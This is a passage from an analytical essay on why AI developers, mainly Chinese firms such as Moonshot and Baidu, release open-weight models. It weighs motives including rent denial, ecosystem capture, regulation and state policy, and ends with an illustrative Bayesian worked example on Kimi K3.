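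They also point to reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chan's argument requires somebody other than the laggard to have spare machines. By November 2026, spare machines were harder to find. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) reported that start-ups hosting models were struggling to get enough chips because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity. If the hosts are short of chips too, a laggard gains less by letting them run its model.

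Sorting the companies by both circumstances shows where the evidence is missing.

| | Sells cloud services | Does not sell cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of machines | Alibaba publishes most of its models; ByteDance keeps its best ones closed | Meta published Llama |
| Short of machines | No clear example | Moonshot kept its models closed at first and has published them since 2025 |

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the most useful company to add to the comparison. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, which Nathan Lambert wrote after visiting most of the leading Chinese developers, calls it China's only closed frontier laboratory. Like Alibaba, it has large resources and a cloud business, so neither can explain why Alibaba publishes its models and ByteDance mostly doesn't. One likely reason is that ByteDance has more to protect. Its AI app Doubao passed 100 million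 daily users in December 2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). ByteDance does publish some work, including a coding model and a test dataset.

To separate the effect of the server shortage from that of the cloud business, an observer would need to compare companies in the right-hand column, none of which sells cloud services. The ideal pair would be two start-ups that make their money selling access to equally good models, one with enough servers and one without. Failing that, an observer could compare Moonshot before and after it obtains enough servers for all its customers. If it still publishes its weights within two weeks, the shortage was probably not decisive.

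American export controls began in 2022, and Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023. The company kept its models closed for about two years under those controls, so a shortage that lasted the whole time can't by itself explain why Moonshot began opening its models in 2025.

A company that lacks servers can also license a closed model to a few hosts under contract, as Anthropic does with Amazon's cloud. The lack of servers gives it a reason to let others host the model, but not to let everyone download it. A little-known Chinese start-up might have struggled to get such contracts, though, and a free download was one way to become known.

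The two sides disagree less than it seems. Kotasthane and colleagues concede that a shortage removes one obstacle to open releases, and Chan never claimed that the shortage fully explains them.

### Who gains when models are cheap, and who gains when OpenAI earns less

Companies that publish models sell quite different things, and their businesses suggest which motives they could have.

| Main business | Examples | Gain if models become cheap | Gain if OpenAI and Anthropic simply earn less |
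|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | More companies need chips | Mixed, because both use many chips |
| Cloud services | Alibaba, Amazon | More companies rent servers | Small |
| Advertising | Meta | Cheaper AI features in its apps | Less danger of depending on a stronger rival |
| Deliveries, phones | Meituan, Xiaomi | Cheaper AI features in their products | Close to none |
| Access to its own models | Moonshot, Zhipu | Little, since their own prices fall too | Direct, because their competitors are weaker |

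Nvidia's reasons for building open models are unusually well documented. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, one of the vice-presidents who lead the work on its Nemotron models gave two. First, Nvidia has to design chips for future AI, and its customers can tell it only part of what they know, because that knowledge was expensive to acquire. By training its own models, Nvidia learns which calculations to speed up. Second, Nvidia has a chance to sell more whenever more people build with AI.

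Catanzaro denied that Nvidia did this out of charity and called it "a business decision". He also praised the closed laboratories, which buy Nvidia's products, so he had good reason to be polite. But what Nvidia publishes fits his account. It releases training data as well as weights, and Lambert pointed out to him that releasing data carries legal risk. Nvidia wouldn't need to take that risk if it only wanted to undercut OpenAI, but it might if it wants researchers everywhere to train models on its chips. The first reason better explains why Nvidia trains models than why it publishes them, since it could learn just as much about chip design from a model it kept private.

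Lambert thinks Nvidia has a less friendly motive for supporting open models, which is to avoid depending on a few large customers who could design their own chips and reduce its profits. Much of that benefit would come from having more small customers, and Nvidia would keep it even if somebody repaid OpenAI for its losses. Nvidia might also bargain more easily with a poorer OpenAI, but the repayment would remove that benefit. This is close to rent denial, except that the target is a customer and Nvidia isn't behind in chips.

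Meituan, a meal delivery company, and Xiaomi, a phone maker, have both published language models, although OpenAI's losses would barely help either business. In his account of his visits, Lambert describes companies that want to control the technology they depend on. They publish a general model, learn from outsiders' feedback, and keep versions tuned for their own products private. These are probably the clearest cases of open releases that aren't meant to deny rivals their profits. The companies also gave up few sales, since neither relied on selling models for its income.

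Advertising is a less reliable guide. RedMonk notes that Google and Meta can both pay for AI out of their advertising profits, but Google has kept its strongest models closed, while Meta published its best ones for years. Meta then kept Muse Spark closed in spring 2026, even though it still had its advertising business and there was more rent to deny, since OpenAI and Anthropic were earning far more than when Llama came out. One change was that Meta now wanted to sell access to its model. Keeping the model closed is only moderate evidence that rent denial was not enough on its own to make Meta release a model openly, because Muse Spark trailed the leaders and might not have limited their prices much.

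Rent denial is therefore most plausible as a motive for companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu that compete with the leaders for the same customers. They also depend on selling models, so they give up more revenue by publishing them than Meituan, a meal-delivery company, does. Chipmakers, cloud companies and Meituan also release open models, whereas we would expect most releases to come from direct competitors if hurting the leaders were the usual reason.

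### Why Moonshot and Baidu opened their models in 2025

Moonshot and Baidu, China's largest search company, sold closed models until DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Within months, both began releasing open ones. The leading companies charged high prices before and after the switch, so an observer can ask what else had changed.

The Wire China describes Moonshot as one of the most talked-about Chinese start-ups of 2024, mainly because its Kimi chatbot could handle very long texts. It lost momentum when DeepSeek became famous, and then began to publish its models. Reuters' *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave* (2025) reported that the company was trying to win back its position in the Chinese market with Kimi K2, released in July 2025. Its engineers relied heavily on DeepSeek's published work to build K2. So Moonshot opened its models when it was losing ground to a Chinese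 competitor, and one would not expect a shortage of servers to be its most pressing problem at that point.

A developer who worked on K2 gave three reasons for the decision in a blog post just after the release, quoted in translation by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. The first was "to gain reputation", because a closed K2 would have attracted much less attention. The second was help from outsiders, who within 24 hours had made compressed versions and one for Apple computers that Moonshot lacked the staff to make. The third was discipline, because a published model has to be good on its own, while a closed chatbot can rely on multiple models and hand-built workflows that users can't see. None of these reasons requires OpenAI to lose anything, though one employee's public post can't rule out other motives among the managers.

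Baidu changed course more abruptly. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that only closed models were workable, according to Silicon UK's *Baidu Shifts Ernie AI Model To Open Source*. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would stop charging for its Ernie chatbot and would publish the next Ernie model from 30 June. That month, Robin Li told financial analysts DeepSeek had taught Baidu that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption", because people try an open model out of curiosity (Li, 2025, *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5*).

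Baidu needed the adoption that a free model could bring. It had been the first large Chinese technology company to launch a chatbot like ChatGPT, but Fortune (2025) reported that ByteDance's and Moonshot's chatbots had become more popular and that developers paid more attention to Qwen and DeepSeek. In the last quarter of 2024, Baidu's advertising revenue fell by 7% while its AI cloud revenue grew by 26%. A free model that brought in cloud customers would have helped the growing part of its business.

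Baidu had less to lose by publishing its model because of the Chinese price war, which new offers from DeepSeek and ByteDance had intensified in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). A company that can no longer charge much for a model gives up little revenue by publishing it. But ByteDance went through the same price war and kept its best models closed, so low prices alone were not enough to make a company publish.

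Imitation fits the timing best. Chan told The Wire China that once a leading company does something, "it's safer to follow that path than to not", and that this happens in many Chinese industries. Hugging Face describes similar changes at Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax within months of R1. Still, a company that copies a competitor expects to gain from it. DeepSeek's success showed the others that they could gain attention and users, which Robin Li and the Moonshot developer both mentioned.

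Spoiler intent fits the timing less well. Once R1 was free, a company that cared only about damaging OpenAI could have left that to DeepSeek, but many more companies began to publish models. One could reply that R1 had also shown how much a free model could frighten American investors, and that K2 was good at tasks R1 was not built for, such as using software tools. Both points are reasonable, but they explain less than the competition for users in China does.

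These cases are not independent, however, because DeepSeek's success, the price war and growing interest from the Chinese government all affected the companies at about the same time. Five companies that changed course together therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Baidu's decision to keep Ernie 5.0 closed helps a little. It unveiled the closed model in November 2025, less than five months after it began to publish Ernie 4.5, and continued to publish smaller models under a permissive licence, VentureBeat reported. Ernie 5.0 was still closed when it went on general sale. By then it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the LMArena leaderboard, and Baidu's share price reached a four-year high, according to The Stack's *Baidu's 2.4 trillion param GPT rival goes GA, investors love it*.

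Robin Li's argument about adoption applied to Ernie 5.0 as much as to Ernie 4.5, so adoption alone can't have been enough reason to open a model. The simplest explanation is that Baidu now had a model it could sell. Someone who suspects rent denial could accept this and add that a company loses interest in cheap models once it has rents of its own. Of the possible motives, the reversal counts most clearly against a belief in openness, which Li had never claimed.

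Kai-Fu Lee's comparison of Chinese developers to a study group suggests another explanation, that open developers save each other money. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, cites estimates that about 80% of the computing behind a leading model goes into research and the rest into the final training run. When DeepSeek explains in detail what worked, Moonshot doesn't have to repeat the experiments. These savings help explain how so many laggards can afford to continue. They explain less well why any one of them publishes, since Moonshot could read DeepSeek's papers and keep its own results private. Detailed papers would also provide most of the savings even if developers didn't release the weights.

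### Does the law reward open models enough to matter?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers a legal reason to publish their models. It exempts developers of open-source models from some duties to document and disclose how the models work, unless they charge for them. The exemption also doesn't cover models that the Act treats as a systemic risk, a category meant to include the most capable ones. The developers whose models could most limit the leaders' prices may therefore get little or no relief.

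Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, work out how a developer might respond to a rule of this kind. In their model, one company has a general-purpose AI model and a second company adapts it to a particular use. They first bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and the second company decides how much to invest in improving it. If the openness falls below a legal threshold, the developer pays a penalty, which stands for the cost of the duties that open models escape. In the simplest version, revenue equals the quality of the adapted model, and the developer's payoff is:

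payoff = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p (only if ω < θ)

Here ω is openness, θ the legal threshold and p the penalty. The original model has quality α₀ and the adapted one α₁. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, its gain in reputation from an open one is ε, and the cost of running the model is c. Opening the model replaces revenue with reputation, adds the cost of documenting and releasing it safely, and shifts the running costs to others.

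The developer is indifferent between staying closed and just meeting the threshold when the penalty is:

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the developer gets half the revenue, reputation is worth 0.15, running costs are 0.01, and adaptation adds nothing to quality. For a model of quality 1, the penalty must reach 0.5 × (0.5 + 1 − 0.15 − 0.01) × 1 = 0.67 before the developer opens it. For a model of quality 5, it must reach 3.35. A penalty of 1 would open the weaker model, while the developer of the stronger one would pay and stay closed. (In the full model the two companies renegotiate δ when the rules change, so the real calculation is less tidy.)

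Qiu and colleagues find that a badly chosen rule can do harm. If the threshold is too demanding, the developer keeps the model closed and bears the extra cost, and if the penalty is also very high, it may withdraw the model. A moderate rule can leave both companies better off when the model is weak, but when the model is strong, the rule can at most help the second company at the developer's expense.

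Their results also bear on rent denial, though they don't discuss it. Even without regulation, developers in the model tend to open weaker AI models and close stronger ones, because a strong AI model earns more when customers have to pay for it. The model includes only one developer, so spoiler intent can't explain this result. We would therefore expect the familiar pattern, in which laggards publish their AI models and leaders don't, even without spoiler intent. The model can't rule out spoiler intent in reality, and the researchers list competition between developers as a subject for later work.

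A developer that opens a model to qualify for the European exemption has no reason to go further than the law requires, so its releases should just meet the legal definition and change when the definition changes. In July 2026, however, Moonshot added a clause to the Kimi K3 licence that charges hosts, which makes the exemption harder to claim. Alibaba's terms for Qwen 3.8-Max raise the same difficulty. Meta published Llama in 2023, before the Act was law. The exemption may still have made later releases a little more attractive, particularly for smaller models under standard licences.

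### The industry letter of July 2026

Fear that regulation will restrict its freedom to publish can also motivate a company. Within a week of Kimi K3's debut, officials in Washington were discussing whether to ban American companies from using Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories asked the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models, to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and not to treat all distillation as theft.

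The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Hugging Face. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, which is fair if Meta's Muse Spark doesn't count as frontier. Most stood to gain from cheap models in one of the ways described above. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including Amazon and many companies that mainly use AI in their own products, such as Spotify, Uber and DoorDash.

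Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as the only frontier laboratory to refuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply saying that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter, but doubted that wide access to powerful models would necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

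Axios suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. This works well for Nvidia but poorly for the three leaders, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all sell closed models, though only Anthropic didn't sign the letter. OpenAI and Google also publish smaller models, so they had open releases of their own to defend, and signing didn't oblige them to publish more. Anthropic's refusal fits both its commercial interest and its long-standing worries about safety, and the letter doesn't show how much each mattered.

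A company's absence from the letter's signatories is weak evidence. Thinking Machines was not on the list of signatories that Microsoft posted, although it publishes its models and was a founding member of an alliance for open models that Nvidia launched three days after the letter.

Lobbying of this kind doesn't prove that companies publish models for political advantage. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that K3's debut prompted the letter, and Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI had all published models long before anyone drafted it. A company that has published a model, or built a product on somebody else's, has a reason to oppose restrictions, whatever its original motive was. Many of the signatories had never published a model of their own.

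Better evidence would come from a company that changed its plans because of a rule. For instance, a developer might loosen a licence just before an exemption took effect, while similar developers not covered by the rule kept theirs unchanged. Meta's release of Muse Glimmer on the day Zuckerberg appealed to Washington for support comes closer to this kind of evidence than the letter does. But Meta also wanted developers to notice the model, and a well-publicised essay by its chief executive would have helped with that too.

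## Separate a government's aims from its companies' aims

The companies behind the July letter wanted something from their government, whereas many observers suspect that China's government wants something from its companies. Kotasthane and colleagues, for example, think that China is partly trying to undermine its opponent's business model. But Moonshot and Alibaba have their own investors and may want something different from a release than officials in Beijing do. Evidence of the government's aims is therefore not automatically evidence of the companies' aims, or vice versa.

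### Why a state might pay for what no company would

The free-rider objection is much weaker against a government than against a company. In the earlier example, no laggard would give up 120 in sales to gain 40. A government that cared about all five laggards would weigh their total gain of 200 against the 120 in lost sales. It could cover the publisher's net loss of 80, and the release would still be worthwhile for the group as a whole.

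A government may also value outcomes that don't increase its companies' profits. If OpenAI and Anthropic had less to spend on research, for instance, the American armed forces might get powerful AI later, and a rival state could welcome that delay.

However, the same arithmetic applies to every benefit that many companies share, including cheap AI for factories. If a government paid for open releases, an observer could infer that it saw some shared benefit, but not which one. Suppose the imaginary insurer repaid the American leaders for everything they lost to Chinese models. If Beijing would still want the models published, rent denial is not decisive for the state.

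Often a government doesn't need to pay for a release, because companies publish for their own reasons. Officials can then praise a release they neither planned nor funded. Their praise shows that they like the result, but they might like it for many reasons. To show that the government intended the release, an observer needs evidence that officials did something beforehand that changed a company's decision.

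### Two loops, and neither needs OpenAI to lose money

One of the most detailed accounts of a Chinese state strategy is *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the American Congress. The paper describes two cycles that strengthen each other.

The first cycle is digital. Chinese developers publish models, others adopt and improve them, and the improvements attract more users. DeepSeek, for example, trained one of its smaller reasoning models on top of Alibaba's Qwen. The second cycle runs through the physical economy. Cheap models make it easier for factories, warehouses and robot makers to use AI, their machines produce data that nobody could collect from the internet, and developers use the data to build better models. Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong that inspects its products with AI and high-definition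 cameras. The factory reduced equipment repair rates by 20% and saves more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Small models are often enough for such work, so American limits on advanced chips do little to slow the second cycle.

Luong documents a long history of Chinese government support for open-source software. In the early 2000s the government funded Red Flag Linux, an operating system meant to replace Microsoft Windows. In 2017 a national AI plan encouraged open-source platforms, and the "AI+ Initiative" of August 2025 called for support for open-source AI. The number of Chinese open models rose from 32 to 337 between 2022 and 2025, which Luong says corresponds with state funding and policy support.

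That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Over the same period, American developers added 409 open models, going from 213 to 622, while Chinese developers added 305. The Chinese growth rate was much higher because the starting point was so low. The releases of ChatGPT in late 2022 and Meta's Llama in early 2023 also gave Chinese developers reasons to build and publish models, regardless of what Beijing wanted.

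Luong explicitly leaves open whether China's open-source approach is a strategic preference or an adaptation to necessity, including the shortage of chips. The paper is therefore not proof of a deliberate doctrine, although some of its language suggests one, such as the statement that China "has opted to go all in" on open source and a heading that refers to "State-Directed Open AI".

In Luong's account, the Chinese government mainly aims to spread AI through Chinese industry. It also wants to depend less on foreign software and to make Chinese models the standard that others build on. Lowering American companies' profits is not among the listed aims, although a commission that looks for Chinese threats to American interests had every reason to mention it. The government would still have the aims Luong lists if the insurer compensated American companies for their losses. Similarly, if somebody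 had compensated Microsoft for every lost sale of Windows, the Chinese government would still have wanted an operating system that Microsoft didn't control.

Industrial adoption also explains only part of the behaviour. A factory in Guangdong needs a cheap model, but it doesn't need a software firm in Chicago to have the same one. Beijing could in principle encourage wide use at home and discourage downloads abroad. Its attitude to foreign users is therefore better evidence of its aims than its enthusiasm for open models in general.

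### What the companies did before Beijing praised them

DeepSeek's history is evidence against a state plan. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute and its DigiChina project, describes the company as a little-known offshoot of a hedge fund that seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. China's premier, Li Qiang, invited DeepSeek's founder to a high-level meeting only after the company's V3 model attracted wide attention among AI researchers.

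Luong's own chronology, in an appendix to *Two Loops*, partly supports this. It dates the government's campaign to present China as the world's provider of open AI to after DeepSeek's releases in early 2025. That summer Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum that "China's innovation is open and open-source". By then Baidu had promised to publish its models because it had seen how many users DeepSeek gained.

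Meinhardt and colleagues think the Chinese government also played a substantial part, by training engineers, funding research and supporting the construction of computing centres. Some developers are closer to the state than DeepSeek was. Zhipu, for example, grew out of Tsinghua University and has state bodies among its investors. Official approval of open source is also older than any of these models, so a Chinese founder in 2023 could reasonably have expected a release to please the authorities. Releasing a model for that reason would be regulatory positioning by the company, and wouldn't require officials to have asked for anything.

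The older policy doesn't show that officials foresaw how open models would affect American AI companies. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the phrase "open source and openness" appeared in the 2017 plan, whose drafters could not have known that large language models were coming. They had a broader idea of sharing technology in mind. Webster also co-wrote the Stanford brief, so the two works offer closely related opinions.

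### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some commentators took this as a decision to back open weights whatever the risks. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 the same day. The timing could suggest coordination, but Moonshot might have picked the date on its own to get attention.

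Webster argues that the commentators read one line of Xi's speech and neglected the rest. Xi offered four views on AI. The first favoured openness, while the second called for risk awareness, security and "controllability", and the speech ended with a warning about loss of control. Chinese policy often insists on both development and security in this way. Webster thinks the government was embracing open models but had not decided how to balance them against its wish for control.

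He also argues that the Chinese government can stop a company from publishing weights, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. But a government can consider a release safe enough to allow without having wanted it.

Webster does mention damage to American companies, but as a possible extra among the benefits that Beijing might see. The other benefits, which would remain without it, include attention for Chinese start-ups, goodwill abroad and business for Chinese cloud companies. If Beijing's leaders also wanted to hit back at American chip controls, he writes, cheap open models would challenge the American companies' high prices.

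### Money for developers and rewards for releasing

Subsidies are better evidence of a government's aims than speeches are, because they cost the government money. But an observer has to check what a company must do to receive one. If a developer gets the same help whether or not it publishes its weights, the subsidy can make publishing them more affordable without giving the developer a reason to do so.

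Luong and Meinhardt and colleagues describe several kinds of support, which differ in this respect.

| Support | Who receives it | Could a closed developer benefit as much? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity discounts of up to 50% in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Cloud providers | Yes |
| Subsidies for using models online or buying licences to them | Customers | Yes |
| Education, research funding and computing centres | The whole industry | Yes |
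| Local funding for open-source AI | Developers and projects that work with open-source communities | No |
| Encouragement to count open-source contributions when assessing academic work | Universities and research institutes | No |

The first three kinds would help ByteDance, which keeps its best models closed, as much as DeepSeek. The subsidy for customers may even favour companies that charge, since a free model has no licence fee to subsidise. Cheap power is also less valuable than it sounds. Luong notes that data centres in the three regions were running at only 20–30% of capacity, so the discounts may have been meant to fill unused space.

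The last two kinds do reward openness. Luong reports that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. That is small compared with the roughly $200 million it costs to train one frontier open-weight model, and the academic incentive matters little to a company such as Moonshot. Neither incentive seems to depend on whether the model could take customers from OpenAI. A local official who wants start-ups to move to Hangzhou has good reason to fund open-source projects, whatever their effect on American profits.

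### From talk of limits to draft export controls

According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. The commerce ministry led the talks, which involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials had not made a decision by July.

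The talks about restricting foreign downloads are modest evidence against rent denial as a leading state motive. An open Chinese model can lower OpenAI's prices only if OpenAI's customers can use it, and many of them are outside China, so restrictions would have limited the harm to American companies. The evidence is only modest because ministries discuss many options they never adopt. Officials might also have valued the damage to American companies but worried more about security. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that researchers expected Beijing to reconsider open releases as the models became more useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

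On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The public could comment until 15 November, and companies must register exports of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect.

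A close reading by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine, sets out which models the draft would restrict. One condition is enough:

- the developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train the model
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 all pass the second threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls short of it but meets the third condition. The published versions of K3, Qwen and V4 Pro are largely unaffected because they are already public. Ernie 5.0 is closed, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

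In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 谢 and 黄 (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson on releasing unpublished AI technology as open source. The spokesperson said companies would get automatic licences, so in most cases they could go ahead as soon as they filed. Companies can sell online access to a restricted model from China without an export licence. They need one to install the model on servers abroad, although it can be automatic if the servers belong to the developer's own cloud.

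Suppose Baidu builds a closed successor to Ernie 5.0 and a bank in Singapore wants to run it in its own data centre. Baidu would have to apply for an export licence, which the government could refuse. If Baidu instead published the weights worldwide, it would get the licence automatically. It would be strange for rules meant only to keep control of technology to favour publication, because published models are the hardest to control. The government evidently sees some benefit in open releases that outweighs the loss of control.

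The ministry says it wants to support an open-source ecosystem and international exchange. The draft rule is consistent with that aim, but also with wanting to make Chinese models a global standard or to reduce American profits, so the rule alone can't show which aims the government has. The automatic licence isn't much of a reward either. Before October a company could publish without applying for a licence, so getting one automatically only spares it most of a burden that the new rules would create.

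The first registrations suggest the burden is light for now. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained rights to release models openly and license them abroad. The companies did not immediately comment, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). But registration gives officials advance notice of a release, which would make it easier to stop a later one.

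The strictest part of the draft would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict models trained on "important data", whatever their size. If some factory data falls into those categories, Beijing would be protecting what Luong's second loop produces. It would let general-purpose models circulate but keep in China some of the models that Chinese industry had improved. That makes sense for a government whose main interest is industrial.

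### What would show rent denial by a state

The clearest evidence of a government's own aims would be pressure on companies to keep publishing after it stopped benefiting them. While publishing is profitable, nobody can tell whether the government would have insisted on it. The company in the earlier example would gain 145 by publishing but lose 160 in sales, so it keeps its weights private. If officials offered it 20 on condition that it published, or threatened its licence to operate if it didn't, the release would be the government's decision.

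Even that would not show why the state wanted the release. If officials only wanted to help Chinese factories, they could accept a licence that made the model free only inside China. If they insisted on a worldwide release, they would want something from foreign users, perhaps influence or adoption of a technical standard. Rent denial would become the best explanation if officials pushed hardest for free access in the markets where the leading companies have their paying customers. For example, they might tell Moonshot to give up its share of revenue from American cloud companies but let it charge hosts everywhere else. An internal document that set targets for American companies' prices or revenue would be even stronger evidence.

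No official pressure to publish models has come to light, and several companies have acted as though there were none. ByteDance keeps its best models closed, Baidu did not publish Ernie 5.0, and Alibaba held back its most capable Qwen 3.6 model. Moonshot asks hosts to pay. Officials may have objected in private, and they do have ways to put pressure on companies. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports that some DeepSeek executives are under travel restrictions. But the companies still kept those models closed or charged for them, so any pressure to publish was too weak to change their decisions.

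A defender of the state theory could reasonably reply that Beijing had no need to make Baidu release its models openly while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were voluntarily publishing models strong enough to hold down the leaders' prices. The decisive test would be whether Beijing intervened when the last strong Chinese open developer wanted to stop publishing.

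## Combine the evidence without overstating it

The evidence about a single release often supports several explanations. For Kimi K3, the old remark by Moonshot's founder that laggards might open their models "to stir things up" sounds like rent denial, but the hosting clause counts against it. Moonshot also published a technical report with the weights, as a company that wants researchers' respect might do. An observer who picks the most striking of these facts can reach almost any conclusion. Observers can use probability theory to weigh the facts together and see how much of the answer comes from their own guesses.

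### What makes a fact count as evidence

A fact favours one motive over another only as far as it was more probable under the first motive than under the second. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = probability of the fact under motive A ÷ probability of the fact under motive B

Suppose that six in ten companies that publish mainly to capture an ecosystem would charge hosts, compared with one in ten that publish mainly to deny rivals their profits. A clause charging hosts then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of ecosystem capture. An observer who first thought the two motives equally likely should now think ecosystem capture six times as likely as rent denial. One who first thought rent denial three times as likely should now think ecosystem capture twice as likely.

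People easily reverse these probabilities. The 0.6 is the chance that a company seeking an ecosystem would add a hosting clause. The chance that a company with a hosting clause is seeking an ecosystem is different because it also depends on how common the other motives are and how often they lead to such a clause.

Some facts have a ratio of 1, so they don't help distinguish between motives. By Taboga's account, K3 was very near the frontier at its release and came second only to Claude Fable 5 in one test of office work. A downloadable model that good would take business from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a company would also want a good model if it were trying to impress researchers, attract developers or please its government. If a strong open model has a probability of 0.9 under every motive, seeing one doesn't change how likely the motives are relative to each other.

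In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) calls evidence "diagnostic" if it helps to tell explanations apart. His example, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, is a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to help a doctor work out which illness it is. He warns that most of the evidence for a favourite explanation often fits the others too.

### A worked example with Kimi K3

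The table below applies the method to K3. The probabilities are illustrative judgments, not measurements. The "main motive" is the one that contributed most to the decision. Each motive starts with a probability of 20%. Recruiting and research reputation share a row because these three facts barely help distinguish between them.

| Main motive | Founder's 2024 remark | Hosting clause | Technical report with the weights | Product | Result |
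|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent denial | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 11% |
| Talent and reputation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 34% |
| Belief in openness | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 1% |
| Regulatory positioning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 8% |
| Ecosystem capture | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.108 | 46% |

Each number is the probability of the fact if that motive were the main one. A founder who would later publish a model to hurt his rivals might well have described open source as a way to stir things up, so the remark gets 0.5 under rent denial. A believer in openness would probably not have called it irrational to publish a leading model, so the remark gets 0.05 there. The hosting clause gets only 0.1 under rent denial because a fee makes the open model more expensive, which protects the leaders a little. The report is likely under every motive but most likely if Moonshot wanted credit from researchers.

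To combine the facts, multiply across each row. For rent denial:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025

The five products add up to 0.236, and each motive's probability is its product divided by that total. For rent denial, that is 0.025 ÷ 0.236, or about 11%. The starting probabilities cancel because they are all equal.

On these judgments, ecosystem capture is the most likely main motive, but its probability is still slightly below 50%. Belief in openness falls to 1% because two of the facts were each given a probability of only 0.05 under it. That result is fragile, since few people can tell whether they mean 0.05 or 0.15, and using 0.15 for both facts would raise it to 7%.

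### Change one judgment

Someone who suspects Moonshot of rent denial could object to the 0.1, because an open model with a hosting fee can still hold down the leaders' prices almost as well as one without. A company that wants to hurt its rivals also has to pay for its next model. So perhaps a spoiler would add a hosting clause with a probability of 0.4. The product for rent denial is then:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.100

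The total rises to 0.311 and rent denial to 0.100 ÷ 0.311, or about 32%. Ecosystem capture falls to 35%, and talent and reputation falls to 26%. Two observers who agree on every fact and on fourteen of the fifteen judgments can therefore reach different figures for rent denial, about a tenth and about a third.

They disagree about how spoilers behave, so more quotations from Moonshot's founder would do little to settle the question. To settle it, they would need to know how often companies with a proven wish to hurt their rivals charge for hosting. No laggard's motive is documented well enough to establish that rate, so an honest answer should give both figures.

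Leaving out one fact at a time shows which matters most. With the original judgments, the probability of rent denial would be 6% without the founder's remark, 14% without the technical report and 30% without the hosting clause. An observer with limited time should therefore spend it on the licence.

The starting probabilities also matter. Starting every motive at 20% assumes that rent denial is as common a main motive as any other. For rent denial, 20% may be too high, since many open models come from companies that gain little from OpenAI's losses. But it may be too low for Moonshot, which competes directly with the leaders. The next table varies the starting probability of rent denial and divides the remainder equally among the other motives.

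| Rent denial starts at | Result if a spoiler adds the clause with probability 0.1 | Result if the probability is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 9% |
| 20% | 11% | 32% |
| 40% | 24% | 56% |

Three facts are too few to make a sceptic and a suspicious observer agree. They lower the probability of rent denial in every row of the middle column but raise it in the last column, because there the clause is only weak evidence against rent denial and the remark is evidence for it.

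### A minor motive can still be decisive

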